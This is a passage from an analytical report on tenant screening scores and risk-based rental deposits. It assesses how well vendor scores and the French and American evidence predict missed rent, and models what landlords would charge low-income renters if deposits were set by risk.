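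ResidentScore is now in version 4.0, according to TransUnion's *Resident Score*. It relies on much the same information as an ordinary credit score. RentSpree's *What is a Resident Score?*, a help page from a company that offers the score, lists weights of 30 percent for past bill payment and 26 percent for the share of available credit in use. According to SmartMove, the corresponding weights in a general credit score are 40 and 34 percent. TransUnion claims an improvement of only 7 percent over generic credit scores, which is unsurprising given such similar inputs.

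RealPage launched AI Screening in 2019 to replace an older model, according to RealPage's *AI Screening*. The product draws on more than 30 million records of how leases turned out, and RealPage has marketed it as a measure of an applicant's willingness to pay. The company was still selling it in November 2026 but described it as a "decision-support tool" for landlords to use alongside their own policies.

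RentBureau gives landlords an applicant's rental record, which they can read directly or combine with a score. In September 2025, Experian added these records to a service that lets renters share their rental and credit histories with a landlord when they apply (Experian, 2025).

SafeRent Solutions' *Predictive Scoring Model* described SafeRent Score as covering damage as well as unpaid rent, the broadest scope of the four scores. SafeRent now seems to promote it much less, if at all. By late 2025 the company was telling applicants that some clients used VantageScore 4.0, a general credit score. MyRental, its service for small landlords, sells TU Rental Score, which is probably the same product as ResidentScore because it has the same range and five credit factors. MyRental was already offering the TU score in April 2024, before SafeRent settled a discrimination lawsuit, so the settlement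 did not cause that change. The CFPB's *SafeRent Solutions* page still listed a risk score in August 2026, so some clients may still be using SafeRent Score.

### Predicting eviction instead of missed rent

Screening companies can observe evictions more easily than missed payments, because evictions usually leave a court record. But landlords respond differently to the same arrears. One may file for eviction after ten days, while another waits three months and agrees a repayment plan. A model trained on eviction filings will therefore predict partly which tenants fall behind and partly which ones rent from landlords who file quickly.

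A score can look better at judging tenants than it is. The CDIA cites a TransUnion analysis in which evicted residents had nearly three times as many earlier eviction and rent-collection records as other residents. Some of the evicted residents may have repeatedly failed to pay, while others may have kept renting in places where landlords often go to court.

The choice of outcome also changes how many tenants count as bad risks. TransUnion estimated in 2019 that about 4 percent of rentals end in eviction. In an older analysis, it put the share with a "bad outcome" at 24 percent. RentSpree's examples of a negative outcome include late payments and payments that fail for lack of funds.

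Neither evictions nor late payments are quite the right measure for setting a deposit. Eviction counts leave out tenants who move away owing money, unless the company also counts these "skips", as TransUnion did in its 2019 model. Late payment counts include many payments whose lateness cost the landlord almost nothing. Late charges make up 82.2 percent of the negative rent records in Experian's 2026 report, and a tenant who pays on the fifth of every month may collect a dozen of them without causing a loss.

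A better outcome to predict would be the amount a tenant still owes at the end of the lease, including for damage. The CDIA says companies already test their models against total unpaid balances. Landlords who want to set deposits by risk should ask for a model that predicts what a tenant will owe, even if it is less accurate than one that predicts court cases.

### Applicants whom landlords refused

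A company has data on lease outcomes only for applicants whom landlords accepted. Suppose 100 people with eviction records apply, and a landlord accepts the ten who have a guarantor or a convincing explanation. If one of the ten defaults, the recorded default rate is 10 percent, whether the rate among the other 90 would have been 10 percent or 40 percent.

Lenders have the same problem, and call attempts to fill the gap "reject inference". These methods usually assume that refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar files. That assumption may be wrong here, because the landlord chose those ten people for reasons the file may not record.

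In addition, screening companies often do not learn whether the landlord accepted the applicant, according to the CDIA. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether the landlord refused an applicant or the applicant chose another flat.

Large rent databases can help, since someone refused by one landlord may later rent from another who reports payments. A landlord could also accept a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how they do. This would give much better evidence, but the landlord would bear any losses, while the screening company and its other clients would share the benefit.

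The missing outcomes make it harder to set deposits for applicants whom landlords currently refuse than for low-risk applicants. Landlords already accept most low-risk applicants, so companies have plenty of evidence about them, although nearly all of it comes from tenants who had paid a deposit. Companies know far less about the people landlords refuse, so a landlord who wanted to accept them with a larger deposit would have little basis for setting the amount.

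### People with thin files

A thin credit file contains few accounts or a short history. Young people, recent immigrants and people who avoid borrowing often have one. A model has little data to tell them apart, so it gives careful and careless people similar estimates. TransUnion says few applicants are unscorable with ResidentScore, but a score based on one recent credit card is less reliable than one based on ten years of payments.

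Adding rent payments gives many more people a score. Experian's 2026 report analysed about 3.7 million renters, of whom 605,321, or 16.2 percent, had no credit score until Experian added their rental history. Almost none of them were then scored as subprime. A separate Experian announcement in March 2026 reported a smaller effect, with only 15.2 percent of previously unscoreable people becoming scoreable. The report may have left out renters who still had no score afterwards, which would explain some of the difference.

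In the same announcement, Experian said that more than 83 percent of people gained points when it added their positive rent payments. This was to be expected, since it added only positive records. A higher score may help someone get a flat, but it does not show that the score now predicts missed rent any better.

Experian's *Minimize your rental risk* (2022) gives a default rate of about 11 percent for renters without a credit score. The rate was 9 percent among those with a positive rental history and about 31 percent among those with a negative one. If the 11 percent is an average of the two groups, only about one in eleven had a negative history. Rental history thus identified a small high-risk group, but lowered the estimated default rate for everyone else by only two percentage points. A landlord who had refused to waive deposits at 11 percent might well refuse at 9 percent too.

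Rent histories also don't help people who have never rented from a landlord who reports rent payments. Bank data could help some of them, because regular transfers to a private landlord appear on a tenant's statements. TransUnion recommends checking bank and payroll data for applicants with little credit history. Companies that sell screening still make most of the case for using bank data to predict missed rent. A good bank balance on the day of application may also not last.

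Even if reporting rent payments to credit agencies improves predictions only slightly, it could give tenants who have paid no deposit something to lose by missing rent. TransUnion says renters are more likely to pay on time when their payments are reported. But the same records could make it harder for a tenant who falls behind after losing a job to rent another home.

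## How far missed rent can be predicted

The second premise is that information available before a tenancy starts can predict missed rent well enough to improve on a blanket rule. The best evidence comes from more than a million leases in France and almost 6,000 tenancies in the United States. In both countries tenants clearly differ in risk, but only a small part of that difference can be predicted from an application. Whether that is enough depends on how the landlord uses the prediction, because a score too weak to justify refusing applicants may still be good enough for deciding who can skip the deposit.

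### Ranking tenants and flagging them

The usual measure of a score is its AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen payer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of defaulters the score flags against the share of payers it flags by mistake.

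AUC does not depend on the base rate, the share of all tenants who default. A landlord needs to know both, because when defaults are rare, even a fairly good score will flag many tenants who would have paid.

Suppose a score flags 300 of the same 1,000 tenants as risky and catches 40.5 of the 65 who default (these are averages over many such groups). That is much better than picking 300 tenants at random, which would catch only 19.5. If the score only sorts tenants into flagged and unflagged, its AUC is about 0.67. But the other 259.5 tenants it flags would have paid, so 86.5 percent of the flagged tenants are false positives.

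The score flags 62 percent of defaulters and only 28 percent of payers, but there are so many more payers that they make up most of the tenants flagged. With a default rate of 4 percent, about 9 percent of flagged tenants would default. If half of the 1,000 tenants were going to default, that share would be about 69 percent. The AUC would be 0.67 whatever the default rate.

The base rate in turn depends on what counts as missed rent. In a 2019 survey, about 4 percent of French tenants said they had been unable to pay on time at least once in the previous year, according to Bézy and colleagues. In February 2026, 94 percent of independent landlords' tenants in Utah paid on time, one of the best records among American states, according to CRE Daily's *Rental Performance Stabilizes for Independent Landlords*. The other 6 percent paid late or not at all in that single month, about the same as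 the share of French Visale leases that led to a claim over three years.

### What French leases show

Bézy and colleagues had unusually good data for testing whether missed rent is predictable, because they could see which Visale leases later led to a claim. They first ran regressions on about a million leases that began between 2016 and 2023, and found that several characteristics were associated with claims. Other things equal, leases with rent at 50 percent of income had about 2.5 more claims per 100 than leases with rent at 30 percent. Students had about 4.4 fewer claims per 100 leases than other tenants. These differences are large, since only six or seven leases in 100 lead to a claim.

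Yet the regression with the most variables explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in which leases led to a claim. Most tenants with a high rent burden paid, and some with a low rent burden missed rent.

The researchers then tried methods designed for prediction, training three models on 70 percent of the leases and testing them on the other 30 percent. The simplest, a logit model, gives each fact about the tenant a fixed weight. The second also sorts income and rent burden into bands, so that an extra €500 of income can change the prediction more for a poor tenant than for a richer one. The third, a random forest, averages 500 decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits tenants into smaller groups with similar characteristics.

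| Model | AUC, tenants with known income | AUC, all tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.665 | 0.687 |
| Logit with bands | 0.668 | 0.692 |
| Random forest | 0.693 | 0.730 |

The second column of results includes many tenants, mostly students, whose income the researchers estimated from other characteristics. The models probably did better in that column because students default less and are easy to tell apart from workers. Bézy and colleagues emphasise the result for tenants with known income, which is below 0.7, and call it poor compared with models of mortgage default that use credit scores.

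The running example is close to the better of the two random forest results. If risk estimates follow bell curves, a score with an AUC of 0.73 that flagged 300 of the 1,000 tenants would catch about 40 defaulters. One with an AUC of 0.69 would catch about 36. (The example's own AUC is lower, at 0.67, because a simple flag throws away the ranking within each group.)

Prediction can be useful even though the regressions explain little of the variation. The random forest explained 3.7 percent of the variation among all tenants. The score in the example explains about 3.5 percent by the same measure, but 13.5 percent of the tenants it flags default, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. When an outcome is rare, a model can find groups with very different risks and still leave nearly all the variation unexplained, because even in the risky group most people pay.

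### How far the French results apply elsewhere

The French models used about a dozen facts, including income, age, rent, location and whether the flat was furnished, but had no credit scores or records of how tenants had paid previous landlords. Moving from the simplest model to the random forest raised the AUC by only 0.03 to 0.04, so using a more powerful algorithm on the same facts would probably improve predictions only slightly.

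The tenants were also a selected group, since Visale exists to help people whom landlords might otherwise turn down. Their median age was 23, and more than half were students. The scheme generally excludes anyone whose rent exceeds half their income, which removes some of the most obviously risky leases. Similar people are usually harder to rank by risk than a varied population, so the same models might be more accurate among French renters as a whole.

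Other features of the test probably made the models look better than they would be in practice. The models used citizenship, which a lawful tenant score might have to leave out, and the year each lease began. There had been less time for claims to arise on leases signed in 2023, so including the year could improve the AUC without adding any information about the tenant. The models were also tested on leases from the same years as their training data, whereas a landlord has to predict outcomes for next year's tenants.

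### What American landlords' ledgers show

*Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses the account books of firms that manage rental homes in low-income neighbourhoods, mostly in the Midwest. The books recorded every charge and payment for 5,809 tenancies that began between 2015 and 2019, more than half of them in Chicago. Only 15 percent of the leases had a deposit, so the data mainly show how tenants pay without one.

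Half of the tenants fell at least a month behind on rent, and 39 percent of those later repaid everything they owed. The share who repaid in full fell to 11 percent among tenants who reached two months' arrears and 3 percent among those who reached three. Half of all tenants owed nothing when they moved out, but 14 percent owed five months' rent or more.

Predicting the first missed payment is of limited use to a landlord, because even a perfect forecast would flag half of the tenants, and almost four in ten of those would go on to clear the debt. The landlords seem to have understood this, since they usually waited until a tenant owed two months' rent or more before filing for eviction. They filed against 24 percent of tenants, about half as many as fell behind.

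Landlords needed to know which tenants would permanently stop paying, and they seem to have been bad at predicting this. About 3 percent of tenants moved in and never paid any rent, and landlords took four months on average to start evicting them. Humphries and colleagues think it unlikely that landlords would have let flats to these tenants if they had foreseen that they wouldn't pay.

### How landlords learn who will pay

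Landlords do learn how reliable a tenant is, but mostly by seeing whether the tenant pays the rent. To measure how quickly they learn, Humphries and colleagues fitted a model to 1,814 of the tenancies, all in or near Chicago and without housing vouchers. The model divides tenants into three types. The most reliable pay in about 99 percent of months, the middle type in 79 percent and the least reliable in only 4 percent. At the start of a lease, about 52 percent of tenants are of the most reliable type, 43 percent are of the middle type and 5 percent are of the least reliable.

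The landlord in the model cannot see a tenant's type, so he estimates it and uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate each month. Suppose a new tenant misses the first month's rent. A tenant of the least reliable type is very likely to do this and a middle tenant is fairly unlikely to, but there are more than eight times as many middle tenants. The chance that this tenant is of the least reliable type rises from 5 percent to about a third. If the tenant also misses the second month's rent, it rises to about three quarters. By the model's estimate, landlords in the study were roughly this sure that a tenant was of the least reliable type when they filed for eviction.

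After one month, the landlord's best guess of a tenant's type is right 60 percent of the time, only a little better than the 52 percent or so from assuming that every new tenant is of the most reliable type. After six months, the best guess is right 80 percent of the time.

Landlords learn this too late to help an applicant, because they have to set the deposit before the tenant has paid any rent and can gather the most useful evidence only after the tenant moves in. A landlord could return part of the deposit after six months of prompt payment, but the tenant would still have to raise the full deposit at the start.

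Even a landlord who knew each applicant's type would make many mistakes, because tenants change. In the model, a tenant of the most reliable type has a 24 percent chance of dropping to one of the other types within a year, and a middle tenant has a more than one in three chance of becoming the least reliable type within six months. The ledgers show this more directly, since some tenants who had paid without fail for two years later fell behind and faced eviction. If the event that caused this happened after they applied, no application form could have included it.

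### How much better data could add

Bézy and colleagues conclude that missed rent is largely idiosyncratic, meaning that it depends mostly on individual circumstances that the available facts do not explain. But a test with a dozen facts cannot distinguish bad luck after moving in from earlier problems that the data did not record. Better data could improve the score if those problems are the main cause, but would hardly help if missed rent is mostly bad luck.

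The timing of defaults suggests that some of the risk is present when the lease begins. Most Visale claims arose in the first six months of the lease. In the American ledgers, 8 percent of tenants defaulted in their first month, and the rate among those who had not yet defaulted fell over the following year. It fell because the riskiest tenants defaulted early and left a safer group behind. If everyone had faced the same chance of bad luck each month, the rate would have stayed flat.

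Payment problems also tend to last. *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (Abramson, 2026) treats persistent risk as the main reason stronger protection from eviction can leave renters worse off in a model of the American market. In the model of Humphries and colleagues, a tenant of the least reliable type has a 96 percent chance of still being that type a month later, which implies a chance of at least 64 percent a year later. Someone who recently stopped paying one landlord would therefore still be a poor risk for the next. This is a good argument for using rent records, although Experian's figures suggest few applicants have bad records.

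Bank transactions might show that an applicant's income has started to fall, which a payslip from two months ago would not. A fair test would score the same applicants with and without bank data, follow them for at least a year, and compare the AUC of the two scores.

Humphries and colleagues could run a small test with richer data than the French researchers had. For some leases in the American ledgers, they could also see the screening report, which listed the applicant's credit score, income, debts, past housing debts and criminal record. Landlords clearly used these reports, since applicants with a court record of housing debt were about 24 percentage points less likely to be accepted and move in. But among the 332 accepted tenants without vouchers, nothing in the reports reliably predicted who would miss rent over the first three or six months.

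The evidence for this result is weak. The researchers used the report's contents to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance. Tenants whose estimated chance was ten percentage points higher paid about one percentage point more of their rent in the first three months. With so few tenants, the true difference could plausibly be anything from two points less to four points more. The landlords had also already rejected the applicants with the worst files, so the test reveals little about how well the reports would rank everyone who applied.

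Still, accepted tenants matter for this proposal because they are the ones who now pay deposits. A landlord who wants to waive some of those deposits has to find differences among these tenants, and a report that helps to reject the worst applicants may be much less useful for that.

### What the vendors claim

Companies that sell tenant scores report better results than the French models achieved. The most informative figures are the eviction rates TransUnion published for an earlier version of its ResidentScore. From the lowest score band to the highest, they were 12.3, 9.4, 5.8, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The AUC also depends on how many tenants were in each band. If the bands were equal in size, it would be about 0.78, clearly above the French results.

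On the same figures, the score predicts less well among applicants with poor credit. If a landlord's applicants all had scores below 550 and were spread evenly over the three lowest bands, the AUC would be about 0.59. Most of the score's predictive power comes from separating people with good credit files from people with bad ones, so it would do little to identify the reliable tenants among low-income applicants with damaged credit. These calculations ignore differences within a band, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

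TransUnion's best-known claim is harder to interpret. Its older marketing said that ResidentScore "predicts eviction 15% better than a traditional credit score". *Understanding the TransUnion ResidentScore*, a help page for landlords by Stringfellow, adds that the 15 percent applies to the lowest 20 percent of the score range. This most likely means that 15 percent more future evictions fall in the bottom fifth of ResidentScores than in the bottom fifth of ordinary credit scores.

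If so, the improvement is small. Suppose a landlord used an ordinary credit score to flag 200 of the 1,000 tenants and caught 30 of the 65 defaulters. A score that was 15 percent better would catch 34.5 if it also flagged 200 tenants, and the share of flagged tenants who would have paid would fall from 85 percent to about 83 percent.

The claimed advantage has also varied. Inman's *TransUnion revamps renter screening model* (2019) put it at 16 percent for version 3.0. TransUnion now claims 7 percent for version 4.0, while SmartMove claims only that ResidentScore predicts eviction risk "better than a traditional credit score". The comparisons may use different measures, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the score has become worse. TransUnion's *TruVision Resident Score* also claims that version 4.0 predicts risk better than rent-to-income ratios, past evictions or past bankruptcies.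 If the comparison is with each of these facts alone, that is easy to achieve, because a score that combines many facts should beat any one of them.

The figures for version 3.0 show the strongest separation between high-risk and low-risk tenants. Inman reported a risk of 28.79 percent for tenants scoring below 520 and less than 3 percent for those above about 600. TransUnion's *Property managers gain greater predictive power to help further decrease future evictions* defines this risk as the chance of being evicted or leaving without paying within 12 months. About 71 percent of tenants scoring below 520 did neither.

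RealPage measures the performance of its AI Screening product in money. In the company's study of 50,000 leases, the average balance owed per move-in was 10.2 percent lower with the product, so about 90 percent of the unpaid debt remained. Elsewhere RealPage advertises a 33 percent reduction in bad debt and almost 8 percent more move-ins. If these gains are real, they matter to landlords, and more move-ins would matter to tenants too. But their size depends on where each landlord set the cut-off and how good the previous screening was. The company's validation study compared the product with RealPage's own older model, so a large gain could also mean that the older model was poor.

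A landlord or regulator judging any of these scores would first need to know exactly which outcome it predicts and over what period. The vendor would also have to publish the number of tenants and defaults in each score band, for leases signed after it finished building the model. Comparing the score's AUC with that of an ordinary credit score on the same tenants would show how much the product adds. Separate results for low-income renters would be especially useful, given how much the AUC can fall among people with similar files. If the score is used to set deposits, its predicted default rates would also have to match the actual ones, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

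### Predicting which buildings have evictions

A model may reach a high AUC for predicting evictions with little information about tenants. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) predicted which rental buildings in and around St. Louis would have an eviction filing, so that caseworkers could visit the tenants and offer help. Using only past filings at each building, their model reached an AUC of 0.76. Facts about the neighbourhood raised this to 0.84, and facts about the owner and the property raised it to 0.89.

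This is far better than the French models' results, but the task was easier. One input was the number of flats, and a building with a hundred flats has many more chances of a filing than a building with two. Another was whether the owner had used one of the lawyers who filed the most eviction cases. These inputs don't help a landlord choose between applicants for the same flat, because the building and the owner are the same for all of them.

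The St. Louis results suggest that a tenant score trained on evictions may partly reflect where people with similar records tend to live and how often their landlords file for eviction.

### What a better score would change

The table compares the score in the running example with three better ones. Each of the better scores correctly classifies the same share of defaulters as of payers. The AUC is calculated as if every score were a yes-or-no flag.

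| Score | AUC | Tenants flagged | Defaulters caught | Flagged tenants who would have paid | Default rate among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.67 | 300 | 40.5 | 86.5% | 3.5% |
| Right about 80% of each group | 0.80 | 239 | 52 | 78% | 1.7% |
| Right about 90% of each group | 0.90 | 152 | 58.5 | 62% | 0.8% |
| Right about 95% of each group | 0.95 | 109 | 62 | 43% | 0.4% |

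When 6.5 percent of tenants default, a score must correctly identify more than 93.5 percent of those who default, and the same share of those who pay, before a flagged tenant is more likely to default than to pay. Nothing in the French or American evidence comes close to that accuracy.

A stricter cut-off helps only a little. If the landlord flagged only the 100 tenants with the riskiest scores in the example, about 21 of them would default, again assuming that risk estimates follow bell curves. The other 79 or so would have paid, and the landlord would miss 44 defaulters instead of 24.5.

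A landlord who used this score to refuse tenants would lose more money than one who accepted everyone. If a refusal costs one month's rent and a default costs five, as above, accepting everyone costs 325,000. Refusing the 300 flagged tenants costs 422,500, of which 300,000 is for empty months and 122,500 is for defaulters the score misses. Refusing an applicant saves money only if their risk of default is above 20 percent, and the flagged tenants' risk is 13.5 percent. The lowest ResidentScore group in 2019 had a risk of almost 29 percent, so refusing those tenants would save money if the same costs applied.

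Landlords may refuse such people anyway, especially if they have another applicant waiting or own only one flat. TransUnion's *Risk Levels of Rental Applicants Improving, But Property Managers Still Face Challenges* mentions both refusals and higher deposits as consequences of a low score. In the example, more than six in seven of the people refused or asked for a higher deposit would have paid their rent.

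A score can be much less accurate if it is used only to waive deposits. If landlords who now take a month's rent as a deposit from everyone took it only from the 300 flagged tenants, the 259.5 false positives would be no worse off than before. The other 700 could move in without a deposit, and 96.5 percent of them would pay their rent. Landlords would no longer hold a deposit from the 24.5 who would default.

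## What happens to deposits when risk is known

A landlord who can tell the 700 safer tenants in the example from the 300 riskier ones could stop taking deposits from the 700 and change nothing else. The third premise, that landlords who predict better ask for less money upfront, more or less assumes they will do this. But the landlord has also learned that the 300 are twice as risky as the average tenant, and may now want far more than one month's rent from them. Whether low-income renters share the gain, as the fourth premise claims, then depends on how many of them are among the 300.

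### A deposit set by risk

Suppose that a tenant defaults with probability p and that a default costs the landlord L. With a deposit of D, the landlord loses L − D in a default, so the expected loss that the deposit does not cover is p(L − D). A landlord who will accept an uncovered expected loss of c on each tenancy, but no more, needs a deposit of at least

D = L − c/p,

or no deposit if the result is negative.

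A blanket deposit implies a value for c, the expected uncovered loss a landlord tolerates per tenant, though few landlords could state theirs. In the example, a default costs 5,000 and the average risk is 6.5 percent. A one-month deposit leaves 4,000 of each default uncovered, so c is 6.5 percent of 4,000, or 260. A landlord with that tolerance needs no deposit from a tenant whose risk is below 5.2 percent, because the expected loss without a deposit is then less than 5.2 percent of 5,000, or 260.

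The 700 unflagged tenants have a 3.5 percent risk, so they pay nothing. The 300 flagged tenants have a 13.5 percent risk, so each pays about 3,070, or three months' rent. Total deposits fall only from 1,000,000 to about 922,000. The unflagged tenants keep 700,000 between them, but the flagged tenants have to find another 622,000, even though most of them would have paid their rent anyway.

The deposit rises fastest just above the 5.2 percent threshold. An increase in estimated risk from 5.2 to 6.2 percent adds about 800 to the deposit, while an increase from 13.5 to 14.5 percent adds only about 130. Small errors in the estimate therefore change the deposit most for tenants of roughly average risk.

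### How much landlords give back

These terms leave landlords better off than before. An unflagged tenant without a deposit costs the landlord 175 on average, well below the 260 the landlord would accept. Landlords could pass on this gain by asking the 300 flagged tenants for less. About 1,600 from each would be enough to keep landlords' total uncovered loss where it was.

| Terms | Deposit from each of the 700 | Deposit from each of the 300 | Total deposits | Landlords' uncovered loss |
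|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket deposit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 260,000 |
| Waive it for the 700, change nothing else | 0 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 284,500 |
| Keep the total loss the same | 0 | 1,605 | 481,000 | 260,000 |
| Apply the same limit to every tenancy | 0 | 3,074 | 922,000 | 200,500 |

A company with 1,000 flats could choose any of these. A landlord with one flat cannot spread the risk, and would probably charge every applicant the maximum. Small landlords may therefore be the ones who ask for three months' rent.

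Waiving the deposit for the 700 and keeping everyone else's unchanged costs landlords 24,500, or 35 for each tenant who benefits, which is about one day's rent. If a flat advertised without a deposit fills two days sooner, the landlord gains more than the waiver costs. Landlords in the Sun Belt, who have empty flats, might well think this worth trying. Landlords in Lagos or Accra have little reason to try it, because they can fill their flats on the present terms.

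### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers missed rent but not damage. If landlords still took a little over 110 from each of the 700 to cover damage such as a broken door, total deposits would be back at 1,000,000.

It also assumes that the one-month deposit shows how much uncovered loss landlords will accept, but they may ask for one month out of habit or because the law allows no more. Suppose the law is the reason, and landlords would accept an uncovered loss of only 150. With accurate scores and no legal limit, they would ask for about 710 from each of the 700 and 3,890 from each of the 300, which would raise total deposits by two thirds.

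Another assumption is that the size of the deposit doesn't affect a tenant's risk. Evidence from car loans casts some doubt on this. In *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, Adams, Einav and Levin (2007) found that default rates rose significantly with loan size, and they see moral hazard as a reason for lenders to limit loans. Tenants with no deposit at stake might also make less effort to pay. The result for the 700 would still hold unless their risk rose by almost half, from 3.5 to 5.2 percent.

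A larger deposit could make the 300 less likely to default because they would have more to lose, or more likely to default because it would take savings that could have covered the rent if they lost their jobs.

Finally, some people can't afford the deposit the formula sets. Those who can pay 3,070 are likely to be safer than the average flagged tenant, since they have savings or someone to borrow from. The landlord would then see fewer defaults than the score predicted, partly because the deposit had excluded people who couldn't pay it.

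### Low-income tenants on either side of the threshold

Poor tenants gain more than rich tenants when a deposit is waived and lose more when it is tripled. The American household from the earlier example has an income of $2,400 a month, $300 in savings and a flat at $1,300 a month. If it saves $210 a month, it needs just under five months to raise the first month's rent alone, or about eleven months with a one-month deposit. If the score puts it among the 300, it needs roughly $5,300, which takes two years to save.

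Many low-income tenants would be among the 300, because income and rent burden are two of the main facts a score can use. In the French data, leases with a high rent burden led to more claims, but leases to students, few of whom earn much, led to fewer. The fourth premise could therefore hold for only some poor groups. Students would probably do well, while a family that spends half its wages on rent might find it harder to move than it does now.

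### A model in which landlords know the risk

In *Rent Guarantee Insurance*, Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh (2024) model an American rental market in which every landlord sets deposits by risk. The landlords see each applicant's age, savings, current income and underlying earning power, which is more than any real score contains. They use this to work out how likely the household is to miss rent in each future month, and ask for the smallest deposit that lets the lease break even on average.

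A tenant who misses a month's rent faces a 48 percent chance of eviction. If the tenant stays, the landlord takes the missing rent from the deposit. Households that cannot afford the first month's rent and the deposit on even the cheapest home become homeless. Homelessness here means living in a shelter, on the streets or, for very poor families, in someone else's home.

Landlords in this world still require deposits even though they know almost everything about their applicants, because they can't know whether a particular tenant will default. Most defaults follow a lasting loss of income whose timing nobody could have predicted. Households without a home of their own would need an average deposit of about $700 to move into the cheapest kind of home, which rents for $350 a month. Riskier households have to pay more. Of all households, 1.42 percent are homeless.

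The researchers adjusted the model to match the actual homelessness rate and the average deposit, so matching those two figures is not evidence that it is right. Its results on who falls behind on rent are better evidence. In an October 2023 Census Bureau survey, poorer renters and those who had just lost a job were more likely to owe rent. The model reproduces this pattern, although the researchers had fitted it only to the overall rate.

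The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that landlords charge every tenant the same rent for the same home, so the deposit has to cover all the risk. Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh note that landlords could instead charge risky tenants more rent, as in Abramson's earlier work, or combine the two. They rule this out because the model would otherwise have many solutions. A household with $300 in savings could afford a small addition to the rent far more easily than a second month's deposit, so the model may overstate how many people risk-based terms would keep out. It may also understate that number, because real landlords can refuse risky applicants, while landlords in the model accept anyone who can pay the deposit.

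### What landlords advertise

Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh also collected about 503,000 rental listings in the 100 largest metropolitan areas from the American classifieds site Craigslist between November 2022 and March 2024. These were the roughly 15 percent of listings from which they could tell what deposit, if any, the landlord wanted.

The median deposit was 0.4 times the monthly rent, and the average was 0.6 times. About 12 percent of the listings required no deposit, a quarter required at least a month's rent, and one in twenty required 1.43 months or more. American landlords already vary deposits considerably, and they seldom ask for close to the three months' rent that the formula would set for the 300.

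Deposits were larger relative to rent in the cheapest homes. Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh attribute this to the higher default risk of the low-income households who tend to live there. That may be right, but landlords write a listing before they know who will apply, so the listed deposit can reflect only the kind of tenant they expect. The cost of repairing damage could also explain the pattern. A ruined carpet costs about as much to replace in a $600 flat as in a $1,200 one, so a deposit that covers it will be a larger share of the cheaper rent.

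The researchers themselves point to damage to explain why more landlords ask for no deposit in the model than on Craigslist.

### Where the law caps deposits

A landlord who may not ask a tenant with a 13.5 percent risk for a deposit of 3,070 has to manage that risk another way. Under a one-month cap, the expected uncovered loss on that tenant is 540, about twice what the landlord in the example will accept. The highest tenant risk that stays within the landlord's limit is 6.5 percent under this cap, 8.7 percent under a two-month cap and 13 percent under a three-month cap, so even three months' rent would not quite be enough for the tenant with a 13.5 percent risk.

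Caps at these levels are common. By Abramson and Van Nieuwerburgh's count, which treats the District of Columbia as a state, the limit is one month's rent in 13 American states, a month and a half in four, two months in 11 and three months in two. The other 21 have no limit.

In the model, a two-month cap on deposits raises the homelessness rate from 1.42 to 2.16 percent, because landlords turn away households whose break-even deposit is above the cap. These households would do better under a cap if someone else covered their missed rent, since landlords in the model ask insured tenants for smaller deposits.

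The size of that increase again depends on rents being fixed. To make up for the missing deposit under a one-month cap, the landlord in the example would need another 280 from each flagged tenant, or about 12 a month over a two-year tenancy, which is little more than 1 percent of the rent. A large landlord might well accept this, but an owner with one flat could still lose 4,000 on a single tenant and may prefer to refuse flagged applicants.

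A better score can raise what the 300 pay to move in if deposits are uncapped, but under a cap, landlords can use it to decide whom to reject. Landlords who could not tell the two groups apart would have accepted all 1,000 tenants on a one-month deposit, since the average tenant just passes.

### What a car lender did with its score

The closest real test of these ideas comes from second-hand car sales. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studies an American company that sold cars on credit to people with low incomes or bad credit records. The details below come from a 2009 draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*. The average applicant had a household income of about $28,000, and almost a third had no bank account.

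Until 2001 every buyer had to make a down payment of at least $600, much like a blanket deposit. Staff at each dealership asked applicants about their work, income and debts, but the company did not look at credit histories. At the end of June 2001 it introduced its own credit score and set the minimum down payment by risk. The minimum stayed at $600 or fell slightly for low-risk applicants, and rose to as much as $1,500 for high-risk ones. Interest rates were mostly at or near the legal maximum for everyone, so the company could not use them to charge riskier buyers more.

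Einav and colleagues compared the year 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001. They had no credit histories for the earlier applicants, so they sorted people in both periods into risk groups by income and debt.

| Risk group | Applicants who bought a car, before and after | Buyers who defaulted, before and after | Average down payment, before and after | Profit per buyer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
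| Low | 57.3%, 56.9% | 61.9%, 59.4% | $762, $996 | $2,267, $3,325 |
| Medium | 54.5%, 52.5% | 68.4%, 63.9% | $725, $995 | $1,617, $2,719 |
| High | 23.5%, 11.9% | 70.4%, 62.4% | $746, $1,055 | $1,331, $2,536 |

High-risk applicants became half as likely to buy a car, probably mainly because of the higher down payment. In other work on the same company, the researchers estimated that each extra $100 on the minimum down payment cut the chance of a purchase by two to three percentage points. At that rate, a $400 increase would cut it by 8 to 12 points, and the actual fall was 11.6 points.

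Most of the buyers the lender lost would have defaulted, but some would have paid. Out of every 100 high-risk applicants in 2000, before scoring, about 16.5 bought a car and defaulted, and seven bought one and paid. After scoring, about 7.4 bought and defaulted, and 4.5 bought and paid. If the applicants were otherwise similar, the higher down payment prevented about nine bad loans and two or three good ones. Applicants who would have defaulted may not have been harmed much, since they would have lost the car anyway.

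Low-risk buyers' average down payment rose by $234, although the minimum had hardly changed, because the company now offered them larger loans and they chose more expensive cars. These cars cost the company $431 more on average, but it charged $1,125 more for them. The buyers got better cars, but the company kept much of the benefit.

This goes against the third premise. A company had required the same minimum deposit from everyone. Once it could predict default, it raised the minimum for risky customers without lowering it much for safe ones. The fourth premise has little more support, since nearly all the customers were poor and the clearest gain was the extra profit of about $1,000 per loan.

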